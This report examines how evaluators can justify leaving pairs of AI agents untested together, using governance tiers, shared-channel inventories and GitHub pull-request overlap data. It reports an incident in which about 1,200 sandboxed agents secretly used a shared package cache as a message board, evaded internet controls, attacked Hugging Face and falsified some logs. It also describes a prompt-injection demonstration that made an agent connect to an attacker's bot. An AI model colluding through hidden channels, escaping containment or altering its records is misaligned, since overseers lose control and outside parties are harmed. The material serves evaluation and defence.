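# Leaving agent pairings untested because they are unlikely to interact: how evaluators can justify it

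## What it means to leave a pairing out of testing

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that gives it tools to act with, such as a browser, a terminal or a connection to a customer database. The software carries out the actions the model selects and returns the results, repeating this cycle until the task ends. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish an agent from a single prompt by this loop of planning, acting and observing in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. Coding assistants such as Claude Code are agents in this sense, and so are browser agents such as Perplexity's Comet, which click through web pages for a user.

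Most evaluations test one agent at a time, which misses failures that arise between agents. Reid and colleagues describe a case in which an agent lacks permission for an action and passes the request to another agent that has it. The second agent treats the request as an authorized instruction and carries it out, even though each agent might pass every test it took alone.

Multi-agent evaluations are meant to catch such failures. The *Survey of Multi-Agent LLM Evaluations*, a student project, uses a working definition that requires a predefined structure in which several distinguishable agents interact with each other or with a shared environment. The survey found 32 such papers. Many use economic or party games, and a game of Werewolf between language models gives little guidance on which agents will interact in deployment.

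A *pairing* is two agents, possibly two copies of the same agent, considered together for testing. An *exclusion* is a recorded decision not to test a pairing because its members are unlikely to interact in deployment. Evaluators need some way to leave pairings out because the number of pairings grows much faster than the number of agents.

### From 30 products to thousands of combinations

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agent products, which form 30 × 29 ÷ 2 = 435 pairs of different products. Each product can also meet a copy of itself, which adds 30 pairs and brings the total to 465. The copies belong in the count because, as Reid and colleagues point out, each running instance of a design has its own context and behaves as a distinct entity. The 30 products also form 30 × 29 × 28 ÷ 6 = 4,060 groups of three different products.

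These figures treat each product as fixed, but all 30 can change with a new version, tool or permission setting, and nine explicitly let the user choose among models from different providers. If each product had just three configurations, there would be 90 configurations in total, which would make 4,005 pairs of different configurations and 90 pairs of identical ones.

Results from testing a product with one underlying model may not carry over to the others. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents on open-weight models, the score of an agent-model combination could not be predicted from the agent or the model alone, and the ranking of the agents reversed when the model changed. Detecting one model upgrade in that study took about 21 runs of each version, and telling the agents apart on one model would take roughly 39 to 113. At 21 runs each, the 465 product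 pairings need 9,765 runs, and the 4,095 pairings of configurations need 85,995. The figure of 21 comes from single agents on one task, so it is only a rough guide to pairings. Two agents responding to each other could well vary more from run to run than one agent does.

Sampling partly solves this problem. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes an evaluation of computer-use agents (agents that operate a screen, mouse and keyboard) with over 8,000 possible configurations for each scenario. Instead of running them all, the evaluators drew configurations at random and did 20 runs for each of 387 scenarios, or 7,740 runs per model. The same design would take about 3.6 million runs for 465 pairings.

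When evaluators sample pairings at random, every pairing has some chance of being tested, so the results provide some evidence about the untested ones. Excluding a pairing removes that chance. No amount of testing on the remaining pairings will reveal a mistaken exclusion, so evaluators have to justify it on grounds other than the test results.

Research on choosing tests under a limited budget does not supply that justification either. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares strategies for picking a subset of benchmark tasks to estimate an agent's overall success rate or find its failures early, but these strategies do not select which other agent should be present.

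### Unlikely to meet, out of reach, or low on the list

Evaluators may omit a pairing because they judge that its agents are unlikely to meet. They also omit pairings when they cannot get access to one of the agents. Staufer and colleagues, for example, left company-internal products and limited pre-releases out of their index so that it would cover systems accessible for evaluation. When money and time are short, evaluators may also leave out some pairings in order to test others. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from a network of governments, advises evaluators to weigh thoroughness against cost when designing a test.

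An evaluator might leave a pairing untested because the two agents seem unlikely to meet, because it lacks access to them, or because the pairing is a low priority. Only the first reason is a claim about deployment, so only that one can be refuted by evidence from deployment. Two internal agents at neighbouring firms might exchange messages every hour while no outside evaluator can run either one. Similarly, an evaluator with a limited budget might give a pairing low priority while fully expecting the agents to meet.

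Readers of a published evaluation can easily miss this difference. If the evaluation lists the tested pairings without explaining the gaps, readers may take each gap as reassurance. An evaluator who labels an inaccessible pairing "unlikely to interact" presents a limit on testing as a claim about deployment. The reasons also overlap. Evaluators often give a pairing low priority because they expect the two agents will hardly ever meet, and that expectation needs its own evidence. The international network asks evaluators to specify what an evaluation covers and to acknowledge any excluded aspects. Its document concerns automated tests of models and puts agent evaluations out of scope, but the same practice suits them well.

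### What counts as meeting

Two agents can affect each other without sending each other messages. Reid and colleagues call any channel through which one agent affects another a *link*. Their examples are a structured API call (a request from one program to another in a fixed format), a message in ordinary language, and a file system that both agents read from and write to. This report uses *channel* just as broadly, so a shared cache also counts.

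Every link depends on what Reid and colleagues call the *substrate*, the shared medium that makes the link possible, such as a network, a communication protocol or a shared file system. An evaluator can argue that two agents have no link, or make the stronger argument that they have no medium in which a link could form. The weaker argument can quickly stop being true. If two agents can write to the same folder but never open the same file, one new task is enough to connect them. If they share no folder, network or service, somebody has to build a shared medium or give them access to one before a link can form. However, agents with internet access share a very large medium, so the stronger argument is available mainly for agents in closed environments.

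In *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems*, Russo (2026) separates three questions about any connection between agents: whether the agent was permitted to use it, whether the agent actually used it, and whether the agent created it or repurposed something that already existed. Evaluators can establish permission from access policies and configuration files, and use from activity logs, provided that the logs cover the channel concerned. Creation and repurposing are harder to establish, because a log may record that the activity happened but mislabel it.

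Russo's example is a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 agents were running in separate sandboxes, which should have isolated them fully from one another, but they used a shared package cache, a store of software components, as a message board. An inspector who checked only for permission would have found a cache working normally. Russo adds that no version history would show that the cache had become a message channel.

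From this he concludes that a connection missing from the records should be treated as unknown rather than absent. In his own data, when a coding agent posts a message through an engineer's account, the repository attributes the message to the engineer, so a count of messages between agents comes out too low. Staufer and colleagues make a similar distinction in their index, where "None found" means they found no public information and "None" means they confirmed an absence.

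The rule still permits exclusions, even though no set of records is complete. A connection can be unknown and still improbable, so an evaluator can estimate the *contact probability*, the chance that the two members of a pairing affect each other within a stated period and population of deployments. The rule does require the evaluator to explain where they looked and whether those records would have shown a connection if one existed. For example, a month of network logs with no traffic between two agents is good evidence that they don't exchange network messages, but no evidence about whether they edit the same spreadsheet.

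### Five kinds of evidence about contact

Evaluators rarely have logs from other people's deployments, so they argue from features that they can observe. Five criteria recur in such arguments.

**Co-location** is the presence of two agents in the same environment, such as a repository, a company network or a marketplace. In consultations with Australian industry in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely connect agents on purpose, but that productivity agents working for different people may encounter each other through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Co-location therefore shows that two agents could interact, but not that they do, since they can work in different parts of one repository for a year. Evidence that two agents are not co-located is better support for excluding the pairing from testing, as long as the list of places where each agent runs is complete.

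A **shared platform or protocol** makes it easy for agents to interact. The Singapore government's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) describes two such protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. Staufer and colleagues found A2A support in six of the 30 products they examined. Users can connect two products that both support A2A with little custom work, but shared support doesn't show that any user has done so. Missing support is also weak evidence that two agents don't interact, because they can still write to the same database, which both may reach through MCP.

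**API exposure** means that outside software, including other agents, can call an agent or its underlying model through a programming interface. The lack of a public API is a barrier to ordinary software, but a weaker one to computer-use agents, which may still reach the agent through a chat window on a public web page. IMDA notes that computer-use agents can do whatever a person can do with a computer and browser, without relying on specifically defined tools and APIs. In a trial by Google and Singapore government agencies, a computer-use agent tested real chatbots through their user interfaces.

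**Market presence** is an appealing criterion because widely used products have more chances to meet others, but it is weak evidence of whether two particular products are used in the same place. Suppose two products each run in 1,000 of 10,000 firms. If firms adopt them independently, about 100 firms will have both. If one vendor sells them as a bundle, the figure could be 1,000, and if they compete for the same job, it could be close to zero. Staufer and colleagues accept a search volume of at least 10,000 as one sign that a product has significant influence, but search volume measures interest rather than use, and they caution that enterprise agents typically attract fewer searches than consumer products do.

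**Intended use** is the purpose for which a developer designs and advertises an agent. It is a fair guide to how most customers will first use the agent, but a poor guide to how far their use will expand. Anthropic advertises Claude Code for coding, for example, but Staufer and colleagues include it in the index, which excludes coding-only agents, because it can perform general-purpose tasks through code. An evaluator who dropped a pairing of Claude Code with a scheduling agent because one writes software and the other books meetings would be relying on the advertised use and overlooking those other tasks.

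The five criteria address Russo's questions unevenly. Intended use and API exposure mostly concern what somebody permitted, while co-location, shared protocols and market presence concern opportunity. None of the five establishes that a channel was used, and none can rule out that an agent will repurpose one. The criteria also overlap. Products sold for the same purpose tend to run in the same places and support the same protocols, so an evaluator who finds that a pairing fails three criteria may have only one independent piece of evidence.

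### The two ways to be wrong

An evaluator can leave out a pairing that does interact, or test one that never will. The cost of unnecessary tests can be calculated in advance and is limited to the number of runs times the cost per run. The damage from wrongly leaving out a pairing depends on its *conditional harm*, the harm to expect if the two agents do interact, and may have no obvious limit. Because nobody is watching the omitted pairing, this mistake also tends to go unnoticed until monitoring in deployment or an incident reveals it.

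This asymmetry argues for testing when in doubt, but only up to a point. With a fixed budget, each run used on two agents that never interact is unavailable for two that do, so too much caution can leave pairings that do interact untested. Evaluators have to weigh both how likely two agents are to interact and how much harm would result if they do. A pairing that interacts once in a thousand deployments may deserve a test if the harm would be severe, while one that interacts daily over a shared lunch menu may not. A numerical criterion for excluding pairings requires estimates of both quantities.

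Published guidance gives evaluators little help in deciding which pairings to leave untested. IMDA recommends testing agents individually and together, but its advice on testing before deployment contains no rule for which combinations to omit. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) wrote in the Gradient Institute report *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that the governance of such systems had no established standards or mature practices, and in their 2026 report they still call for new standards for evaluating them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices in AI evaluation as a whole as "only beginning to emerge". A check of the available guidance found no standard for excluding agent pairings, but it did not cover the catalogues of ISO, IEEE or ITU, where one may exist.

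The closest thing to a usable rule is IMDA's advice that organisations define triggers for reviewing a system again, such as model updates, modified tools and changes in the business context. A decision to leave a pairing untested depends on the same factors. A new integration can connect two agents that previously had no channel between them, so the evaluator who excluded the pairing needs a way to learn of the change.

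## Agents kept apart inside one organisation

An evaluator can most easily justify leaving a pair of agents untested when one organisation runs both. Suppose a hospital group uses a coding assistant in its software team and a separate agent to process supplier invoices. The group decides which systems each agent can reach, controls the network between them and keeps the logs. An evaluator inside the group can check whether the two agents have affected each other, whereas an outsider comparing two vendors' products mostly has to infer it.

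Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under common rules, which they negotiate among themselves or accept from a platform operator. In *open environments*, no common authority governs the agents, and nobody vouches for the other agent in an interaction.

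One product can appear in all three tiers, because the tier depends on where an organisation deploys the agent. A coding agent works under singular governance in a company's private repository and under federated governance in an open-source project with contribution rules. If it calls an unfamiliar outside service during a long task, it has entered an open environment. An evaluator who excludes a pairing therefore has to specify the deployment as well as the two agents.

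### The evidence available at each tier

Under singular governance, the operator can collect nearly all the evidence itself. Reid and colleagues recommend logging the full chain of execution, including each agent's actions, hand-offs and intermediate outputs. They also recommend giving every running instance its own identity and a named owner, so that the operator can distinguish two copies of the same agent in the log. The operator can use these records to graph how information moves between agents. It can also run all the agents together in a sandbox, in the configuration it plans to deploy, and let them interact over many rounds, because some failures take time to develop.

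These records can still miss contact between agents. If several agents act through one service account, the log shows the account but not which agent used it. Some agents can start sub-agents, which may keep running unnoticed after the original agent stops. An inventory that lists only the agents people deployed on purpose will omit these sub-agents.

Two agents in the same company may not be under singular governance. Reid and colleagues count any unit with its own governing authority as an organisation, even a division or a team. If the hospital's software team and finance department each set their own agents' permissions and keep separate logs, the pairing is closer to the federated tier, at least until someone can see the permissions and logs on both sides.

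Under federated governance, each organisation's logs normally cover only activity within that organisation. To combine these logs, the participants need a shared way of identifying agents and a shared log that reveals tampering. Reid and colleagues suggest that each participant cryptographically sign its record of its own agents' actions. A signature commits the participant to the record's accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the recorded actions happened. Likewise, the reliability of a signed log that shows no contact between two agents depends on how reliable the logging was.

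The participants can also test their agents together in a shared environment. An organisation without access to one can build stand-ins for the other agents, but the results depend on how well it guessed their design. The platform operator, if there is one, can often support an exclusion better than either participant, because it can see traffic from both.

In an open environment, an operator can log every connection its own agent makes, but often cannot tell who runs the agent at the other end, or whether it is an agent at all. Identity schemes help only with agents whose operators have adopted them. Test results also go out of date as the other agents change. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its evaluation in a marketplace with a handful of rivals and, six months later, competes with dozens of agents for scarce slots.

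They also point out that one example can show that an agent has a capability, while no practical amount of testing can rule a capability out if the agent has an incentive to hide it. Similarly, one logged message shows that two agents interact, but a long period without messages only makes it less likely that they will. In an open environment, the set of possible counterparts is unlimited, so an evaluator will struggle to defend excluding any particular pairing. Testing the agent against a deliberately hostile counterpart, as Reid and colleagues recommend, is a better use of effort because it doesn't require knowing which agents it will meet.

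### How agents met in mid-2026

The consultations behind the framework give some idea of how often companies connect their agents. Reid and colleagues spoke to people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial services firms and startups that supply agents. Companies mainly used productivity agents internally, where staff or software could check the output, and narrowly limited agents to serve customers.

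Companies rarely connected agents deliberately. The main exception was coding tools that start several worker agents to divide up a task. Some customer-facing systems also used one agent to route queries to another, but often only one agent was active at a time and it passed on the whole original request, which left little room for misunderstanding. Reid and colleagues had not yet seen a company intentionally connect different agents across several business functions.

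This finding supports excluding a pairing like the hospital's coding assistant and invoice agent, but it covers only planned connections. Agents can still interact by accident through shared documents, calendars and codebases. For example, two employees who share a calendar can connect their assistants just by giving each one access to it.

An empty file misled agents in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents that came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. According to Reid and colleagues, four agents searched for the list for four days, although humans repeatedly told them that it did not exist. These agents also shared a group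 chat, so contact between them was expected. The case is evidence about the harm that can follow if agents interact, but it does not show how often office agents open each other's files.

The consultations also found that consumers' own agents had started using company services. A company that builds a service agent for human customers may wrongly conclude that it governs every agent in the system. A customer can send a browser agent to the service, and the company's inventory won't list that agent because the company didn't deploy it. A separate interface for agents doesn't solve the problem, because undeclared agents can still use the interface for humans, and capable agents increasingly solve the CAPTCHA-style puzzles meant to stop them.

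The hospital's invoice agent has the same weakness. It reads suppliers' documents, which their agents may have written. The hospital can make a good case for not testing its two internal agents together, but it has almost no grounds for saying that the invoice agent never interacts with an outside agent.

An evaluator can reasonably conclude from these consultations that planned connections across business functions were unusual in mid-2026, but cannot derive a probability of contact from them. The consultations covered a selection of organisations, and Reid and colleagues present the results as a snapshot of a fast-moving market, without any rates of contact. The people they consulted could describe the connections their companies had built, but were less likely to know about accidental contact through a shared folder, which is the kind evaluators are most likely to overlook when they exclude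 a pairing.

### Enforcing an exclusion

An operator that controls its agents can stop them from interacting, so it does not have to predict whether they will. Reid and colleagues discuss such restrictions mainly for agents that face unknown counterparts. An organisation can limit what such an agent does by giving it a narrow goal and few tools, making it follow set procedures, and requiring it to pass information on in a fixed format. It can also confine the agent to an approved list of services, so that the agent treats a web address from another party as text and does not connect to it.

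The approved list is the important part of the case for an exclusion because it lets the evaluator argue that neither agent can reach the other through any listed service. Testers can check this before deployment. Without the list, the evaluator has to argue that the two agents will probably not meet, which depends on what users and agents happen to do. The operator also has to change the list to create a new connection, which gives it a clear point at which to reconsider the exclusion.

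An organisation can lock down an agent by limiting what it does or what it connects to, but only limits on connections reduce the contact probability. Many of the locked-down agents that Reid and colleagues describe, such as customer service portals and document processors, still take input from strangers' agents. If a company removes a service agent's power to issue refunds, it reduces the conditional harm of a meeting with a customer's agent, but the meeting is just as likely as before. Tight limits on what an agent can do are therefore not evidence that two agents won't meet.

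The restrictions also make the agent less useful. Reid and colleagues accept that a locked-down agent is far less general-purpose than an ordinary assistant, and they recommend the approach for straightforward tasks that need a little more flexibility than conventional software offers. The hospital could lock down its invoice agent without making it much less useful. Its coding assistant would be harder to lock down, because programmers want it to install software, read documentation and run tests, and each of these tasks requires access to a service that other agents may also use.

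The operator also has to keep the agent from changing its own restrictions. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by researchers at Zenity Labs, who planted instructions that made an agent add a new chat connection and use it to answer an attacker's bot. A list of the agent's connections at launch would not have included that bot. To find such weaknesses, Reid and colleagues recommend *containment testing*, in which testers take the place of the agent's model and try to break out of its restrictions.

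### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had the advantage of being the only organisation in charge when it ran internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026. It had launched the agents itself, and it controlled their sandboxes and the services they used. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI reading records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

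In the incident mentioned earlier, roughly 1,200 agents used a shared service as a message board, although they ran in separate sandboxes. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its models had communicated through unauthorised channels, got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

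Many exclusions can depend on one assumption. A group of 1,200 agents contains 1,200 × 1,199 ÷ 2 = 719,400 pairs of running instances. Most of these pairs probably never exchanged a direct message, but all of the agents could use the same board. If an evaluator had excluded every pair because the agents ran in separate sandboxes, the shared board would have undermined all 719,400 exclusions.

For the same reason, evaluators should not treat the contact probabilities of such pairs as independent. Each agent that found the board made it more useful to the next, and Wijk and colleagues report that over 50 agents were taking part within a few hours of the first message. If each pair had had a separate one-in-a-million chance of contact, the expected number of pairs in contact would have been less than one.

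Testing the agents one at a time would also have missed part of the danger. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Almost all of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. This left only three pairings of models: each model with a copy of itself, and the two models together. An evaluator could have tested all three if anyone had expected the agents to interact.

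### What the incident leaves open

The incident is weak evidence of how often agents meet in ordinary deployments. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, and the research model that made up most of the group was not intended for release. The benchmark's designers estimated that around 30 to 40% of its targets were impossible to solve in the required way. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. Many agents also had a reason to cooperate because they faced the same obstacle at the same time.

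A coding assistant and an invoice agent have no such common problem. Most of OpenAI's agents did not use the board, even though they had one. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so if that means at least 20,000, no more than 6% used the board. That percentage cannot be used to estimate the probability of contact in an office, where the tasks, the models and the number of agents all differ.

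The counts are approximate. The investigators had well over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while. A small part of the activity was missing from the data. The investigators did not examine whether the behaviour belonged to a broader pattern.

Still, the incident is relevant beyond one experimental model. GPT-5.6 Sol is publicly available, although OpenAI had switched off its usual filters on cyber activity for these tests. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had been improvising unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026, and the investigators mention reports of similar boards in incidents with other companies' agents. At a minimum, the incident shows that two agents can affect each other even when each has its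 own sandbox.

### Intended and tested separation

An architecture diagram shows how the designers intended to separate the agents. It is a reasonable place to start, but it can show every sandbox correctly and still omit the service through which the agents communicate. To establish whether the agents are separate, an evaluator needs an inventory of shared services, a test of the separation and live monitoring.

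The inventory should list everything that both agents can reach and record whether each agent can write to it or only read it. It should include services that people don't usually think of as means of communication, such as software repositories, caches, log stores and calendars. At the hospital, the coding assistant and the invoice agent might share a document store and a login system. The evaluator could still leave the pair untested, but would have to explain why neither service is likely to carry anything from one agent to the other. If the inventory is empty, the evaluator should probably check it again, since two agents on the same company network nearly always share some service.

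Stopping at the most obvious shared service is also risky. Most of the communication that Wijk and colleagues found was on one board, but the agents had used a different board some hours earlier and also exchanged some files through outside services. If an operator had closed only the main board, the agents might have continued communicating elsewhere.

Testers can check the separation by trying to get information from one agent's environment to the other's. In a simple test, one tester leaves a harmless marker wherever the coding assistant can write, and a colleague looks for it from the invoice agent's side. The containment testing described above is more demanding. The result depends on the testers' skill, time and freedom to combine several services. Since the OpenAI agents achieved more together than they probably could have alone, a test with a single tester or a single agent may overstate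 how well the separation holds. A failed attempt to cross is useful evidence that the separation would withstand efforts of about the same strength, but not stronger ones.

Monitoring can show what the agents do after deployment if it covers the right channels, but somebody has to respond to it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, and the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. An evaluator who cites monitoring to justify leaving a pairing untested should therefore state who receives the alerts, how quickly they must investigate and whether they have the authority to stop the agents.

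The agents must also be unable to alter the logs. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the cases they found were small-scale experiments, but they could not rule out subtler cases. If an agent can alter its own log, a lack of recorded contact is weak evidence that no contact took place. Records from the network or the shared service are better, as long as the agents can't change those too.

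This evidence goes out of date at different speeds. An inventory can become wrong in an afternoon if an administrator connects both agents to a new document store. A test of the separation can become unreliable even if the network stays the same, because an agent running on a new model may find a route that it missed with the old one. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because "your agents are going to be much more capable in six months".

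Her warning concerns agents with the same motivations as those in the incident, so it applies less strongly to an invoice agent with a narrow task and no reason to seek out other agents. But the hospital would still be relying on a test of a model it no longer uses. It should treat a change of underlying model as a review trigger, an event that reopens the exclusion before its review date, and repeat the test with the new model instead of relying on the old result. A new shared service or wider permissions should also reopen the exclusion.

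## Agents from different vendors in the same GitHub repositories

Anyone, including an outside evaluator, can read the history of a public software project. GitHub hosts such projects in repositories, which hold each project's files and a record of every change to them. Coding agents from competing vendors now submit changes to the same repositories, and researchers have used the records to count how often the agents' work overlaps. An evaluator who wants to leave the pairing of OpenAI's Codex and the coding agent Cursor untested, for example, can therefore start from measured rates of overlap.

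### Pull requests and co-active pairs

A coding agent can submit its work as a *pull request*, a proposed set of edits to the project. An automated rule, the developer who launched the agent or the project's maintainers then merge the edits into the main version or close the pull request. Until then the pull request is open, and other people and agents can propose their own edits, sometimes to the same files.

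*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) covers 932,791 pull requests by five products: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. Each product has a different vendor, so agents from different products are also from different vendors. The counts below come from a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (bookmarks that roughly indicate a project's popularity). The agents opened these pull requests between 24 December 2024 and 30 July 2025.

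Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, call two pull requests *co-active* if they were open in the same repository at the same time. If Codex opens a pull request on Monday and a maintainer merges it on Wednesday, it is co-active with one that Cursor opens there on Tuesday, but not with one opened on Thursday. A co-active pair is fairly strong evidence of co-location, because both agents had edits pending in the same project, but it doesn't show that either agent noticed the other's work.

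Xu and colleagues found co-active pairs of pull requests in 1,129 of the 2,807 repositories (40.2%), and 79.4% of the pull requests were open at the same time as at least one other. But nearly all of the pairs were from the same product. Only 2,896 of the 580,913 pairs (0.5%) crossed vendors, and these came from 122 repositories (4.3%).

The definition misses agents that work one after the other. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, reports that 57.7% of the merged pull requests in the subset had been open for six minutes or less. An agent that starts an hour after one of these is merged will build on the first agent's code, but the two pull requests never overlap. Xu and colleagues partly allowed for this by adding up to seven days to both ends of each pull request's open period. With the full seven days, cross-vendor pairs rose from 2,896 to 7,681, but their share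 of all pairs fell from 0.5% to 0.06% because same-vendor pairs grew much faster.

### Choosing a denominator

In that result, more contact between vendors went with a smaller percentage, so the 0.5% can't be a good measure of how likely contact is.

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of pull requests, so a few busy repositories dominate a pooled count. Ten repositories account for 91.4% of all co-active pairs. As a hypothetical example, if one repository has 100 open Codex pull requests, they form 4,950 pairs. A single Cursor pull request adds 100 cross-vendor pairs, about 2% of the new total. If a second repository has one open pull request from each product, its only pair is cross-vendor. Codex and Cursor overlap in both repositories, but the second contributes only one of the 5,051 pooled pairs.

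Russo's threshold study uses a narrower definition, counting two pull requests as *in contention* if they were open at the same time and modified at least one of the same files. After dropping pull requests with incomplete records, he found 42,600 such pairs in the same subset. In 698 of them, the two pull requests came from different products. The table compares his figure with several derived from Xu and colleagues' counts.

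| Population | Size | Cross-vendor cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs open at the same time | 580,913 | 2,896 pairs | 0.5% |
| Pairs open at the same time that changed a common file | 42,600 | 698 pairs | 1.6% |
| All repositories in the subset | 2,807 | 122 repositories | 4.3% |
| Repositories with at least two agent pull requests | 1,574 | 122 repositories | 7.8% |
| Repositories with any co-active pair | 1,129 | 122 repositories | 10.8% |
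| Repositories that received work from two or more products | about 233 | 122 repositories | about 52% |

The last row combines figures from two papers. Russo reports that 8.3% of the repositories, or about 233, received pull requests from at least two of the five products, and Xu and colleagues found cross-vendor overlap in 122. So among the repositories where two vendors' agents were both used during those seven months, roughly half had pull requests from both open at the same time.

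To justify excluding a pairing, an evaluator needs a contact probability for a stated population of deployments, and a repository is much closer to a deployment than a pair of pull requests is. For popular open-source projects that use some coding agent, 4.3% is a reasonable starting point. The last row applies to a company that already runs Codex and Cursor in one repository, and an evaluator who used the 0.5% there would get an estimate too low by a factor of about 100. The share of pairs shows how much of the overlapping work crosses vendors, which could help an evaluator divide test runs by volume.

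The repository figures combine all ten cross-vendor pairings. Cursor with Codex made up 1,476 of the 2,896 pairs, followed by Devin with Codex at 407 and Copilot with Codex at 369. The other seven pairings shared the remaining 644. An evaluator would therefore have a better case for leaving Claude Code with Devin untested than Cursor with Codex. It is hard to tell how much better, because the subset contains only 459 pull requests by Claude Code and would contain few pairs involving it even if its users mixed products freely.

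Overall market share would have predicted these numbers very poorly. If the five products' pull requests had been distributed at random across the repositories, about 53% of pairs would have involved different vendors. The actual figure is a hundred times lower because projects that use one agent heavily tend to keep using it. This is also a reason not to exclude pairings between copies of the same product. Evaluators can easily overlook Codex with Codex when listing different products, but it is the pairing these data most clearly support testing.

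### Do the rare pairings cause more trouble?

Two agents that are unlikely to interact could still be worth testing together if an interaction would cause serious harm, and the first evidence suggested that it might. Xu and colleagues took one same-vendor pair from each of 625 repositories and one cross-vendor pair from each of 122 repositories, then tried to merge the two changes in each pair using Git, which tracks versions of files. Git reports a conflict when it can't combine the edits on its own, for instance when one agent rewrote a file that the other deleted. Among the pairs they could still retrieve and merge, 48 of 115 cross-vendor pairs conflicted (41.7%), compared with 119 of 601 same-vendor pairs (19.8%).

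However, besides the number of vendors, the two groups differ in their mix of products and come mostly from different repositories. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AGENTICFLICT*, simulated merging 107,026 unmerged agent pull requests into their target projects and found conflict rates of 32.31% for Codex and 15.43% for Copilot. These conflicts were with the project itself, not with another agent, but they show how a sample with more Codex pull requests could produce more conflicts regardless of who wrote the other change.

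Three months after publishing the first paper, Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026) revisited the comparison in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*. They used each product's conflict rate with itself to estimate that cross-vendor pairs would have a conflict rate of 37.4% if crossing vendors made no difference. On that estimate, the mix of products accounts for about 18 of the 22 percentage points between the two groups.

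Sixty repositories had both a same-vendor pair and a cross-vendor pair that could be merged. Comparing the two pairs within each repository kept project size, language and development practices the same. The cross-vendor pair conflicted in 26 of these repositories and the same-vendor pair in 17.

McNemar's test, which is used for matched data like these, counts only the repositories where the two pairs had different results. It leaves out the 11 where both pairs conflicted and the 28 where neither did, because they don't show which kind of pair is worse. In the remaining 21 repositories, only the cross-vendor pair conflicted in 15 and only the same-vendor pair in six. If crossing vendors made no difference, either result would be equally likely in each of the 21, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 6, in either direction, would occur about 7.8% of the time (p = 0.078). This is above the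 usual 5% cutoff, and Subramanian and colleagues do not claim a cross-vendor penalty.

Their caution seems right, but the test doesn't show that the penalty is zero. A gap of 15 percentage points remains in the matched repositories, and 21 informative cases are too few to tell whether it is real. Cross-vendor pairs also conflicted more often, at 31.8% against 20.9%, in a larger set of merged pull requests that edited the same source files, but that comparison isn't matched by repository. The same three people wrote both papers, so independent researchers have yet to test this.

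Some of the conflicts may also have little to do with the other agent. In 79 of the 167 conflicting pairs, the two agents had not edited any file in common. This can happen because Git compares both changes with the last version they share. If one agent started from a more recent version, its branch also carries everything other contributors added in the meantime, which can conflict with the older change. Subramanian and colleagues managed to rebuild 48 of the 79 pairs from a common starting point, and all 48 then merged cleanly. They could not check whether the older change would have conflicted with the main project anyway.

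However, a clean merge can hide worse problems than a merge conflict. A conflict is fairly mild, because Git stops and somebody has to resolve it before the code goes any further. Git checks only whether the text fits together, so it can merge one change that renames a function with another that calls the function by its old name. Neither paper tested whether the merged software ran.

If vendors make no difference to merge conflicts, evaluators could learn most of what they need to know about conflicts between Codex and Cursor by testing Codex with Codex, and could skip testing the mixed pair for conflicts. This would be justified by the similarity of the pairings, not by how rarely the agents interact. It would need separate evidence for each kind of failure, and so far there is some evidence only for merge conflicts.

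### Shared files and messages

Russo gives a hypothetical example of the quieter kind of failure. One agent rewrites the function that decides which days belong to a billing period and mistakenly leaves out the last day. A maintainer merges the change. A second agent, working on its own pull request, updates its copy of the project, and one of its tests starts to fail. It makes the test pass by leaving out the last day in its own code as well. Reverting the first change no longer removes the error, because the second agent has written it into another function.

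The two agents in this story never exchange a message, so a search of the message logs would find nothing. To see how much such a search might miss, Russo compared the number of messages that coding agents' accounts had posted on other contributors' changes (4,674) with the number of pairs of changes in contention (42,600), a ratio of about one to nine.

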